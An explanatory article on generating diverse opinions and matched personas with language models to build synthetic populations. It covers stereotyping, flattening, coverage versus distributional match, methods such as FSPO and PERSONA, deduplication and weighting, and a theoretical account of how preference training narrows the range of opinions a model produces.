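# Generating diverse opinions and matching personas with language models: the method, its uses, and the evidence on stereotyping and lost diversity

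## What the method does and what it is used for

The method starts with a contested question, one on which informed people disagree because their values, interests or experience differ. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant, lists several perspectives on the question, each a stance with the reason for it. For each perspective, the model then writes a persona, a short profile of the sort of person who would hold it. A persona written to fit a given perspective is called a matched persona. Enough personas make a synthetic population, a set of imagined people that stands in for a group of real ones. Companies and researchers use synthetic populations to train assistants, try out products, imitate opinion surveys and find views that a discussion has left out.

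### A worked example

Take a city that is considering a ban on private cars in its centre. The prompt might read:

> Should the city ban private cars from its centre? Give four different perspectives, each with its main reason. After each, describe in two lines the kind of person who would hold it.

A plausible output follows. It is an illustration, not a transcript from any particular model.

| Perspective | Matched persona |
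| --- | --- |
| Ban private cars completely. The air would be cleaner and children could walk to school safely. | Maya, 29, a graphic designer who rents a flat near the centre. She cycles to work and has never owned a car. |
| Do not ban them. Customers who cannot park will go to the retail park instead. | Frank, 58, who has run a hardware shop on the main street for thirty years. He thinks the council does not understand small businesses. |
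| Ban them, but exempt disabled people and anyone driving them, who have no other way in. | Margaret, 74, a retired teacher with bad hips. Her daughter drives her to hospital appointments in the centre. |
| Improve the buses first and ban cars later, because many workers cannot yet get in without one. | Daniel, 41, a nurse who lives in an outer suburb. His early shift starts before the first bus. |

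To use the table, a reader has to believe that people in the city hold these views, that the views differ from one another, and that the people who hold them are like Maya and Frank. These assumptions are easy to miss because the table looks sensible. Any one of them can be false while the others are true.

The prompt specifies four perspectives, so a model will normally supply four. If it specified fifteen, the model would normally supply fifteen, and the last few might be views that nobody in the city holds. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on how models represent disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn more generally that a varied answer can include viewpoints that the relevant population does not support.

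Whether two views count as different depends partly on how finely one distinguishes them. Margaret and Daniel both accept a ban on a condition, but they would disagree if the council announced a ban for next spring with exemptions for disabled passengers. That ban would suit Margaret but leave Daniel with no way to get to work, so they hold two different views. A fifth entry, "ban cars but let residents drive in", would be Margaret's view with a different exemption, so a count of five would overstate the variety.

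Even when a view is real and common, the persona matched to it may be unlike most people who hold it. Suppose the city has 100,000 adults, 2,000 of whom keep shops, and 60% of shopkeepers oppose the ban, compared with 50% of everyone else. Frank is a believable opponent because shopkeepers are more likely than other people to oppose the ban, but he is also a very unusual one, since shopkeepers make up only 1,200 of the 50,200 opponents, or about 2.4%.

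### Stereotyping, flattening and homogenisation

Stereotyping means linking a view or trait to a group more strongly than is true of its real members. Maya alone is not a stereotype, since young renters who cycle and want the ban surely exist. Stereotyping can only be detected by comparing many outputs with real people. If 60% of the city's young renters favour the ban but 95% of the generated ones do, the model has stereotyped the group.

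Flattening is the loss of differences among members of one group. If the prompt is run fifty times and every shopkeeper in the results opposes the ban because of lost trade, the results leave out the bookseller who would like café tables outside the door and the grocer who is sick of the fumes. Flattening can happen without stereotyping. For example, real shopkeepers might be split between fierce support and fierce opposition, while every generated shopkeeper is mildly opposed. The group's average may then be about right, but none of the generated shopkeepers resembles a real one.

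Homogenisation is a loss of variety across generated texts or simulated people, whatever group they belong to. All four people in the table have a practical reason for their view and a personal circumstance that neatly explains it. None of them is angry, objects on principle to a council telling people how to travel, or has simply never thought about the matter. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe a similar result from a simulated car crash. Personas from existing methods stayed polite and collaborative even after a distracted driver had badly damaged their car.

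Stereotyping and lost diversity can occur together. Smith (2026) found in the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that synthetic survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. The first fault raises measured diversity and the second lowers it, so a single diversity score can look acceptable when both are present.

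### Coverage and distributional match

The table lists four views but not how many people hold each one, because the model was not asked for that. The four rows do not mean that a quarter of people hold each view. For some purposes, the missing shares do not matter.

Coverage is the share of the views or traits found among real people that appears at least once in the generated set. If $H$ is the set of views that real people hold and $G$ the set that the model produced,

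$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|G \cap H|}{|H|}.$$

Distributional match is how closely the shares of each view in the generated set agree with the shares among real people. One common way to measure the disagreement is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|P_M(y) - P_H(y)\right|,$$

where $P_M(y)$ is the share of view $y$ in the model's output and $P_H(y)$ its share among people. Zero means perfect agreement.

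*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the distinction between a model that sets out the whole range of reasonable answers ("Overton pluralism") and one that gives answers in the same proportions as a target population ("distributional pluralism"). It also named "steerable" pluralism, the ability to answer faithfully from one stated perspective.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with a question similar to the car ban, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their hypothetical city, 50% want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are. A model that lists each view once has full coverage, but its equal shares are 0.17 away from the true shares. Suppose the true shares were instead 50%, 30%, 19% and 1%, with the last group wanting every existing car-free street reopened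 to traffic. A synthetic population with shares of 50%, 30%, 20% and zero would be only 0.01 away from the true shares, but it would miss one of the four views.

The right property to ask for therefore depends on the use. A firm testing a route planner for the new car-free centre needs coverage, because the user who breaks the product may be the one in a thousand whose wheelchair only fits in a van. Paglieri and colleagues argue that in stress-testing generally, rare users with extreme behaviour drive the critical failures, yet leaving them out barely affects how well a method matches the shares. A newspaper forecasting a referendum on the ban needs a distributional match, because a complete list of views with the wrong weights is useless for predicting the result.

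A forecaster also has to specify whether the forecast is for the whole population or for each group within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' shares gets the overall result right, at 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points within each group. The newspaper could still print the overall forecast, but a campaign that used the group forecasts to decide which neighbourhoods to canvass would choose the wrong ones.

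Paglieri and colleagues point out that anyone with a fully covered population can re-sample it to match whatever shares they like, but someone has to know those shares, which normally means asking real people. Re-weighting by view also doesn't change which personas hold each view, so the number of opponents would be right but they would all still be Frank.

### Opinion first or persona first

The worked example uses opinion-first generation, in which the model lists perspectives and then describes who would hold each. In persona-first generation, someone first writes or samples the personas, perhaps a thousand adults matching the city's census proportions, and then asks the model what each of them thinks of the ban.

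On paper the order should not matter. Write $v$ for a view and $p$ for a kind of person. By the rules of probability,

$$P(v)\,P(p \mid v) = P(p)\,P(v \mid p),$$

so a model that sampled correctly at every step would produce the same mixture of people and views either way. Models do not sample like that. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to give one outcome per call. It gave the same answer on all 200 calls, yet when the prompt asked for the whole distribution in one go, the same model gave a correct split of 70 to 30. This is an extreme case of mode collapse, a model's tendency to return its few most likely answers far more often than their share in the data it learned from.

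Mode collapse has different effects depending on whether the system generates personas or opinions first. Suppose again that 60% of shopkeepers oppose the ban. A persona-first system that always returns the most likely answer will make every shopkeeper oppose it, so the proportions of opinions are wrong even though the proportions of people are right. An opinion-first system includes each view in its list, so the minority view survives, but the profiles lose variety and the opponent is always a shopkeeper. Opinion-first generation is therefore better for covering the range of views, while persona-first generation at least offers a way to aim for the population's distribution of opinions.

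Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, used the opinion-first step to get varied answers for training a personalised assistant. When the question is how to learn to cook a delicious meal, the viewpoints include watching a video, using a recipe book and taking a class. They argue that listing viewpoints reduces "stereotypical personas", and support this with sample profiles. Their explanation of the cooking example casts some doubt on this, because it assigns the video to a younger, more tech-savvy person and suggests that the book or the class may suit an older population. In other examples the viewpoint is itself a kind of person, such as a student backpacker or a digital nomad for budget travel in Europe, so the model has already matched the view to a holder before being asked to.

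In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) started with personas rather than opinions. They took census microdata, the individual records of real Americans, and used a model to fill in the rest of each profile. They then paired personas with questions at random, because if each topic came with the people who discuss it most, a model trained on the data might learn to associate the topic with that group and adopt the group's opinions. Opinion-first generation lacks this safeguard because it chooses each persona to fit an opinion.

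Personas that start from real demographics can still misrepresent opinion, because a model often writes most of the remaining detail. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted personas into four tiers, from bare census attributes to a free-form description written by the model. They found that more model-written detail generally moved simulated opinion further from real results.

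### Where the idea came from

Personas are older than language models. The software designer Alan Cooper popularised them in his 1998 book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. They were fictional users, meant to keep a design team from building for itself. In *Personas*, Pruitt and Grudin (2003) describe how teams at Microsoft used them. Early efforts there failed partly because the characters were not believable. A committee had plainly invented them, or nobody could tell how they related to data. Later personas came in sets of three to six, with footnotes tying their traits to market research and interviews. Pruitt and Grudin write that personas "explicitly do not cover every conceivable user".

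In *Ad-Hoc Personas & Empathetic Focus*, the design writer Don Norman (2004) defended personas with no research behind them. In a workshop for a software company, Norman had the group make up three college students on the spot, one of them a "lackadaisical, laid-back goof-off", and found that the exercise produced better designs. Norman argued that such personas need only be "realistic, not real", so long as they characterise the user base. A model's matched personas are similar to these invented students, but their answers can be treated as data, whereas Norman used the students to help designers think about someone other than themselves.

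In *Out of One, Many* (2022, published in *Political Analysis* in 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues proposed counting the answers as data. They turned the demographic details of real survey respondents into first-person backstories and had GPT-3, an early large language model, continue from each one. They called the results "silicon samples" and argued that these are usable to the extent that the model has algorithmic fidelity, meaning that with the right backstory it reproduces the attitudes and response patterns of a particular human group. Their samples reproduced attitude patterns from US surveys, and most later work on simulated respondents starts from that result or disputes it.

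### Uses

One use of the method is to train and test personalised assistants. Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences to train a model that adapts to a user after seeing a few of that user's choices, and Castricato and colleagues built 1,586 personas as a fixed test of whether assistants can serve people who disagree. Training data of this sort must above all cover a wide range of preferences, because the assistant will meet users who differ from the average.

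Product teams use synthetic users to look for failures before real customers find them. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that researchers in marketing have proposed silicon samples mainly for the early stages of a study, such as pretesting questions and running pilots.

Polling is the most demanding use, because the distribution of simulated responses must match that of real people's responses. Gallup, the American polling company, is working with the firm Simile to compare simulated responses with those of its own panel of real people. Others have used simulated results without waiting for such tests. New Statesman (2026) describes an Axios article from March 2026 that reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses, citing a figure from Aaru, a New York start-up that polls AI-generated personas.

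Finally, organisers of public discussions can use a model to represent people who are absent. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a system for a university assembly on sustainability policy. The system gives a model a stakeholder's profile and a transcript of the conversation, and prompts it to say what that person would agree with, disagree with and find missing. Attributing a view to the wrong person does less harm here than in a poll, because participants can consider a neglected argument regardless of who would have made it. The error does matter if participants come away believing they have heard from the absent group.

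## How one question becomes a synthetic population

Building a synthetic population takes several steps. The builder chooses the questions, and a model lists perspectives on each one and writes an answer from each perspective. The builder also writes or samples personas, and a model labels which answer each persona prefers. Finally, the builder removes duplicates and weights what is left to resemble a real group. Singh and colleagues took most of these steps for FSPO (few-shot preference optimization), their method for training a personalised assistant, and published enough detail to follow a single question through most of the process.

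### Choosing the questions

FSPO learns from pairs of answers to the same question, with each pair labeled to show which answer a particular user prefers. Singh and colleagues built data for three tasks: reviews of films and books, explanations suited to a reader's level of education, and general questions from a wide range of users. Only the last task, which they call Roleplay, uses lists of perspectives. They prompted GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, for questions that anyone might ask and for questions tied to a trait, such as an elderly person asking about retirement. One Roleplay question is "Can you suggest a movie for family night?"

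The film question is not contested in the way the car ban is, although people do disagree about films. The authors avoided value-laden questions, reasoning that a bias in travel tips would do little harm. They had looked at PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and people from many countries, and objected to prompts such as those about who is right in the war between Israel and Hamas. Their results therefore do not show that the method works on contested questions.

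Castricato and colleagues instead took the questions for PERSONA from PRISM. They started with 8,011 prompts, dropped any that had no question mark or fewer than five words, and then dropped those GPT-4 classified as uncontroversial, which left 3,868. The filter is easy to run, but it would also remove questions that divide people if GPT-4 misclassified them.

### Listing perspectives and answering from each

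Asking a model the same question many times at a higher temperature, a setting that makes it choose less likely words more often, barely makes its answers more varied. Singh and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 100 Roleplay questions and measured how alike the answers were using cosine similarity, which compares two texts after a model has turned them into vectors. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and semantic distance is usually one minus the score.

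| How the answers were produced | Mean similarity |
| --- | --- |
| One model, temperature 0.3 | 0.96 |
| One model, temperature 1.0 | 0.94 |
| One model, persona steering | 0.81 |
| One model, view conditioning | 0.78 |
| Several models, view conditioning | 0.71 |

Persona steering means giving the model a randomly chosen persona and asking for an answer that suits that person. In Roleplay, this did not work well at first because the personas had too little detail. Knowing that someone is a 46-year-old woman in Asia is not enough to determine what she should watch with her family, so the answers were much the same.

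In view conditioning, the model first lists several viewpoints on the question. The researchers then send a separate prompt for each viewpoint, containing only the question and that viewpoint, and ask for an answer that sticks to it. For the family film, one viewpoint was to avoid mainstream choices and pick a little-known independent film, and the model recommended *Hunt for the Wilderpeople*. Another was to choose something educational, so it suggested a documentary about trees.

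View conditioning accounts for less of the drop in the table than one might expect. Most of the drop, from 0.94 to 0.81, comes from adding any persona at all to the prompt. Replacing the persona with a viewpoint lowers the figure by another 0.03, and adding more models lowers it by 0.07. The extra models came from several families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and some of that last reduction may reflect differences in how they write. A list with a few absurd entries would also score better than a sensible one.

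### Writing personas that can choose

The Roleplay personas start from age, gender and geographic location. A model wrote 30 personas for each combination of these traits, making 1,500 in all, so every combination is equally represented regardless of how common it is among real people.

These seed personas leave a lot open. If a description does not mention diet, a model labelling that persona's preferences might choose vegan cake recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in another. An assistant cannot learn much from a user who contradicts herself like this. Singh and colleagues fixed the problem by refining each persona one pair of answers at a time:

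1. GPT-4o receives the persona, a question and two answers.
2. If the description is enough to settle the choice, GPT-4o labels the preferred answer.
3. If it is not, GPT-4o picks an answer at random and adds a detail to the description, so that a later labeller would make the same choice.
4. The longer description goes forward to the next pair. At the end, the labeller goes back over all the pairs with the finished persona.

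Step 3 is opinion-first generation on a small scale.

To check the effect, the researchers asked GPT-4o to label the same pair for the same persona ten times and measured the entropy of the labels. If the labeller picks one answer with probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero when the labeller always makes the same choice and about 0.69 nats when it is a coin toss. Refinement cut the average from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. The first figure is what a labeller would produce by choosing the same answer about two times in three, and the second corresponds to about 97 times in 100.

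So the refined personas are consistent, which the training needs, but they are not necessarily realistic. Real people are less predictable, and a crude stereotype would also have low entropy because a labeller can always predict its choices.

Singh and colleagues argue that the random choice in step 3 reduces stereotyping. With $N$ pairs of answers there are $2^N$ possible patterns of preference, and random choices could give a persona any of them, including patterns that a model would never associate with, say, an elderly man in Europe. The argument has some merit, but the random choice only happens when GPT-4o treats the description as insufficient. If it treats "elderly" as enough reason to reject a video course, it labels the pair on that basis and the stereotype enters the data. The random choice also comes from a prompted language model, and models can be very bad at choosing randomly,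 like the one that gave the same answer on all 200 calls.

Tossing a separate fair coin for each undecided preference would cause a different problem, because it would remove many real connections between tastes along with the false ones. For example, people who like camping are more likely to like hiking, and this connection has nothing to do with stereotypes.

The three sample profiles that the authors give as evidence of variety seem to show both effects. One is a 51-year-old Asian artist whose paintings reflect her heritage and who is interested in traditional medicine. Another is a 56-year-old financial analyst from Switzerland. The third is a 23-year-old environmental activist from Africa who enjoys dark humour and prefers to meet people online. The profiles differ, but the occupations fit the places a little too neatly, while the dark humour looks like something a random choice might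 add. Three profiles are too few to measure stereotyping.

### Labelling the preferences

Singh and colleagues also used GPT-4o for the labelling. They had it compare two answers at a time because scores for single answers were noisy. They ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and discarded pairs where the choice depended on the order. In the family film example, the persona was a 46-year-old journalist whose description included a liking for variety and innovative experiences, and GPT-4o chose the independent film.

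The researchers then checked how often the personas disagreed, and regenerated data where disagreement was too high. They wanted enough overlap for the assistant to apply what it learned from one user to the next. That is reasonable for training, but it would be a mistake in a population meant to show how divided people are, because it might reduce disagreement on questions that split people evenly.

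### Results with synthetic and real users

The finished data for all three tasks contained about 1.38 million examples. Singh and colleagues used them to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. The trained model is given up to eight of a user's past choices and answers a new question. In one variant, it first writes a description of the user from those choices, then answers with that description in its context.

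GPT-4o judged the answers against those of the original model, using the persona's description. The table gives the win rates for the 1,500 Roleplay users.

| Method | Win rate over the original model |
| --- | --- |
| Original model, shown the user's past choices | 63.2% |
| One model trained on everyone's preferences pooled | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
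| Original model, given the true persona | 90.9% |

Much of FSPO's large gains over the original model could come from learning what the synthetic users like in general, since the pooled model gives every user the same answer and still wins 72.4% of the time. Personalisation does add something, because FSPO's win rate rose from 65.7% with one past choice to 82.6% with eight. GPT-4o, the judge, had also refined the personas and labelled their preferences, so a high score partly reflects how well the assistant has learned GPT-4o's portrayal of these people.

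The trial with real people avoids that circularity. The researchers recruited 50 participants through Prolific, an online research platform, split evenly across genders and continents. Each participant chose between answers to nine questions, and the model used these choices as examples. Participants then compared answers to eleven new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers in 68.2% of comparisons with the original model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned to write answers from the same varied viewpoints. The researchers matched the answers for length, format and number of views, so FSPO's wins were not simply due to longer answers.

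This is good evidence that training on invented people can produce answers that real people prefer. It is weaker evidence that personalisation was the reason, because the trial left out the pooled model, which had often beaten the same original model with synthetic users. A better test would also give some participants answers personalised for somebody else. If those answers won nearly as often, training on the synthetic population would have improved the assistant's answers in general but done little to fit them to individuals.

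The trial also did not test whether the 1,500 personas resemble real people as a group, though they may not need to for this use. Singh and colleagues borrow an idea from robotics called domain randomization, in which engineers train a robot in many simulated worlds with different properties, hoping that the real world falls somewhere among them. By the same reasoning, the personas need to cover the range of real people but don't need to match how common each kind of person is. A poll does need that match, so the trial is not evidence that the same personas can be trusted in one.

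The authors did run one test on more contested material, training FSPO on the PRISM data to predict which of two answers people preferred. It was right on 82.8% of held-out preferences, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. Because the preferences in PRISM came from real people, the result supports the learning method but doesn't show whether generated personas could replace those people.

### Starting from a census, an axis or a role

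Other methods decide who the people are, or how they differ, before listing any views. PERSONA begins with census records. Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove inconsistent combinations of attributes, about 8.5% of the total. They then drew personality traits from published probabilities, and took core values and quirks from a handmade list. GPT-4 filled in the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle. The 1,586 finished profiles roughly follow US demographics, so the researchers did much of the weighting when they drew the sample.

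The preferences are much less firmly tied to real people. For each question, GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer without seeing the persona, then rewrote it to reflect the persona's values. The researchers assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewritten answer, and GPT-4 chose that answer 96% of the time when it played the persona. Each profile had 200 pairs of ordinary and rewritten answers, for a total of 317,200 pairs. No step lists the possible views, so nothing ensures that the rewritten answers cover the range of opinion.

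Castricato and colleagues also asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas and choose between answers as those personas would. Agreement between GPT-4's choices and theirs was mostly 0.6 to 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people even more closely. This shows that people and models read a profile in much the same way, but they may share a stereotype, so a real person who fits the profile might choose differently.

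An axis-based prompt names a dimension on which people differ and asks for categories along it. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) used eleven axes, including religion, politics and diet. For each axis, GPT-4 gave up to five categories and a famous person to represent each one. For religion, it named Joel Osteen for Christianity, Richard Dawkins for atheism, Mayim Bialik for Judaism, Richard Gere for Buddhism and Zayn Malik for Islam. Using famous people lets anyone check the labels against their public statements. Nine annotators did this for five of the celebrities and agreed with GPT-4's labels 78% of the time.

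Tang and colleagues used axes to vary the answers too, after finding that a higher temperature did not help much. They prompt the model to pick the axis most relevant to the question, list up to eight categories, assume that the user belongs to one of them and answer accordingly. The prompt's example categories for religion are Christians, Catholics, Muslims, Buddhists and Jews. Catholics fall into two of these categories, since they are also Christians, while Hindus and people with no religion are missing.

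Choosing an axis also means assuming that people divide along it. If a model used politics as the axis for the car ban, it could easily miss the retired teacher who needs a lift to hospital. The people chosen to represent the categories can also be alike in other ways. All five celebrities on the diet axis are wealthy women living in California, and four of them are white. A model trained on them could not separate the preferences that come from their diet from those that come from the life of a Hollywood actress.

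Role-based prompts are more flexible, because the model invents new roles for each question. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, asked for two to five roles that might have conflicting opinions. In one of their examples, the question is how someone feels after running 26 miles, and the roles are a professional marathon runner, average people, an exercise physiologist and disabled people. To choose among candidate roles, they gave each role $r_i$ a probability

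$$P(r_i) \propto \exp\bigl(\text{relevance}_i + \alpha \cdot \text{contrast}_i\bigr),$$

where contrast is the role's average semantic distance from the other roles and $\alpha$ sets how much contrast counts. This favours roles that stand far apart, which is useful for finding disagreement but makes the set look more polarised than the public may be.

The number of distinct opinions rose as Wang and colleagues added roles, but the gains shrank after about three roles, so they settled on three. They measured this by counting the different options chosen in multiple-choice questions, and one of their two datasets offers only three options, which may partly explain why the gains shrank.

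Next, they sampled several lines of reasoning for each role, took a majority vote and kept only the winning answer. They treated real survey data the same way. In their example of the data format, 69% of Belgians choose option C, so C becomes the correct answer for Belgium and the other 31% of answers are discarded. Keeping a single answer per role makes a model easier to score, but a synthetic population made this way would have no disagreement inside any group.

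### Removing duplicates

Any of these methods can produce the same view twice. Duplicates waste effort, and if every entry on the list gets the same number of personas, a view that appears twice gets double its share.

Tang and colleagues removed near-duplicates automatically. They generated 50 answers to each question and kept 20 that a general-purpose quality model scored similarly, so that preferences would reflect taste rather than differences in quality. This seems to have worked, because a single model trained on everyone's preferences without identifying the users showed little improvement on the questions meant to divide people. They then turned the 20 answers into vectors, sorted them into four clusters and kept the answer from each cluster that was farthest from the centres of the others. The procedure always returns four answers, regardless of how many positions people hold on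 the question.

It also assumes that answers with similar vectors express similar views. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, found that they often do not. In one of their examples, a person wants a practice to be legal and religion kept out of politics. Changing two words reverses the opinion, yet a standard model gives the reversed text a similarity score of 0.87 with the original. A paraphrase of the original argument scores only 0.82. A program that merged everything above 0.85 would delete the opposing opinion as a duplicate and keep the paraphrase as a new view.

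Blair and colleagues tested four embedding models, which turn text into vectors, on 875 such cases. The best model placed the same opinion closer than the opposite one 48.3% of the time, which is about chance, and the worst did so 6.3% of the time. On real comments from online discussions, the same models were right 58% to 65% of the time. They suggest that people who agree also tend to use similar words, which hides the problem. Generated lists may be more like the hard cases, because a language model often writes every entry in the same form.

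Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to measure the diversity of opinions across roles with embedding vectors. They found the scores too sensitive to wording and dropped them. The similarity figures for view conditioning warrant the same caution, since they also come from an embedding model and could fall when the wording changes but the advice does not.

Blair and colleagues trained an embedding model on examples where similarity in wording conflicts with similarity in opinion, and it became better at predicting which statements people prefer. When people had already voted on statements about a topic, a simpler adjustment fitted to those votes worked even better. A person can check a list of four or five views by reading them and asking whether someone could agree with one and reject another.

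### Weighting the result

Suppose that the list now has four distinct views and the builder has written 25 personas for each, so each view makes up 25% of the personas. In a survey of real people, the views have shares of 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%. To match the survey, each persona gets a weight equal to its view's share in the survey divided by 25%.

| View | Personas | Survey share | Weight per persona | Weighted total |
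| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25 | 55% | 2.2 | 55 |
| B | 25 | 25% | 1.0 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 15% | 0.6 | 15 |
| D | 25 | 5% | 0.2 | 5 |

The shares now match, but at a cost in precision. Survey statisticians express the cost as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an estimate with the same random error. A standard formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

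$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The weights add up to 100, and their squares add up to $25 \times (2.2^2 + 1.0^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.2^2) = 25 \times 6.24 = 156$. The effective sample size is therefore $100^2 / 156$, or about 64. The 100 personas provide about as much information as 64 unweighted ones, because the 25 who hold view A have more than half of the total weight.

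Even 64 is too high, because the formula treats the personas as independent draws. If one model wrote all 25 holders of view A and made most of them shopkeepers, they are closer to one person repeated than to 25 different people, and weighting increases the effect of that repetition.

The builder could instead write 55, 25, 15 and 5 personas from the start. All the weights would then be 1 and the effective size would be 100, which is better for estimating averages. But only five personas would hold view D, so equal numbers are better for studying rare views.

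Since the shares come from the survey, the weighted population could only help the builder learn about other matters, such as which compromises people who hold view A might accept.

Weighting cannot restore a view that is missing from the list. If the model had listed only A, B and C, no persona would hold view D, so there would be none to weight. Rescaling the other three to add up to 100% would give about 58%, 26% and 16%, which looks like a complete population. To include view D, the builder has to prompt for more views or ask people what they think.

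## Theory: why lists of opinions narrow and matched personas become stereotypes

A model can leave out a view that was common in the text it learned from, partly because of how companies build chat assistants. They start with a base model, trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Then they ask raters to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward function that predicts the raters' choices, and adjust the model so that its answers score well.

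### How preference training sharpens a distribution

Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to some question, and $r(y)$ for the reward of that answer. The usual training objective for the new model $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

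*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution step by step. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

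$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This formula narrows the range of opinions only when answers of equal merit receive different rewards. If three answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so they keep their original proportions. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for a standard training algorithm.

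Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do, because people like text that is familiar and easy to read. They name this preference typicality bias and write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the extra credit that raters give to text the base model was likely to produce. Since $\exp\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, putting this reward into the solution gives

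$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Among equally good answers the last factor cancels, so the trained probabilities are the original ones raised to a power greater than 1.

Suppose a base model gives three opinions on the car ban 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If $\alpha = \beta$, the power is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the middle column below.

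| Base model | After power 2 | After power 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 78% | 94% |
| 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The rarest opinion loses the largest fraction of its share. The chance of seeing it at least once in ten separate answers would be 65% with the base model and 20% after squaring.

*Verbalized Sampling* bases its evidence for typicality bias on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. If one answer in a pair was more typical by one standard deviation, the odds that raters found it more helpful were 42% to 47% higher. This preference may not be a bias, because a typical answer could also be clearer or better organised, which a correctness score would miss. The preference would cause narrowing either way. But the pairs came from general requests to an assistant, so they don't show that raters prefer common *opinions* on contested questions.

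The strength of the sharpening is also hard to estimate, and the power of 2 in the table was chosen for convenience. The fitted values of $\alpha$, 0.57 and 0.65 for two different base models, can't be put directly into the exponent because they apply to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.57 on the average is the same as 0.0057 on the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, the power would then be about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 that comes from using 0.57 directly.

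Sharpening can also turn a minority view into the majority one when its wording varies less, because the formula acts on individual texts and people can put one view in many ways. Suppose 60% of a base model's answers support the ban, in six wordings with 10% each, while the other 40% all oppose it in the same words. Squaring gives $6 \times 0.1^2 = 0.06$ for support and $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for opposition, so opposition rises from 40% to 73% of answers.

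Narrowing may also have causes other than typicality bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. Ordinary disagreement among raters could also cause narrowing. In the standard model of pairwise choices, if 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the difference in reward is $\log(0.6/0.4)$. Training then multiplies the base model's odds of giving A by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 58 when $\beta = 0.1$. A base model that gave each answer half the time would end up giving A 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred B.

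### Why asking for a list may help

If a prompt asks for one opinion, the most likely reply is the most typical opinion, but if it asks for five, the most likely reply is a typical list, and people seldom repeat entries in the lists they write. Even a model that always gave its most likely reply could therefore supply five different opinions. This is the theoretical case for generating opinions first and then matching personas to them.

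*Verbalized Sampling* works through this extreme case. Picking entries from the list at random gives each one equally often. If the prompt also asks for a probability beside each entry, picking entries in those proportions can, in principle, recover the variety of the base model. The proof shows that a reply with the right probabilities could exist, and that small errors in the stated probabilities cause only small errors in the result. It doesn't show that a real model would write good probabilities. In one set of tests, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse.

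A complete list of opinions can give a pollster a worse estimate of how common each opinion is than a thousand separate answers from the narrowed model. Suppose the true shares of three opinions are 60%, 30% and 10%. A list includes each opinion once, so it implies equal shares, which are 0.27 from the truth in total variation distance. The model's sharpened shares of 78%, 20% and 2% are 0.18 away.

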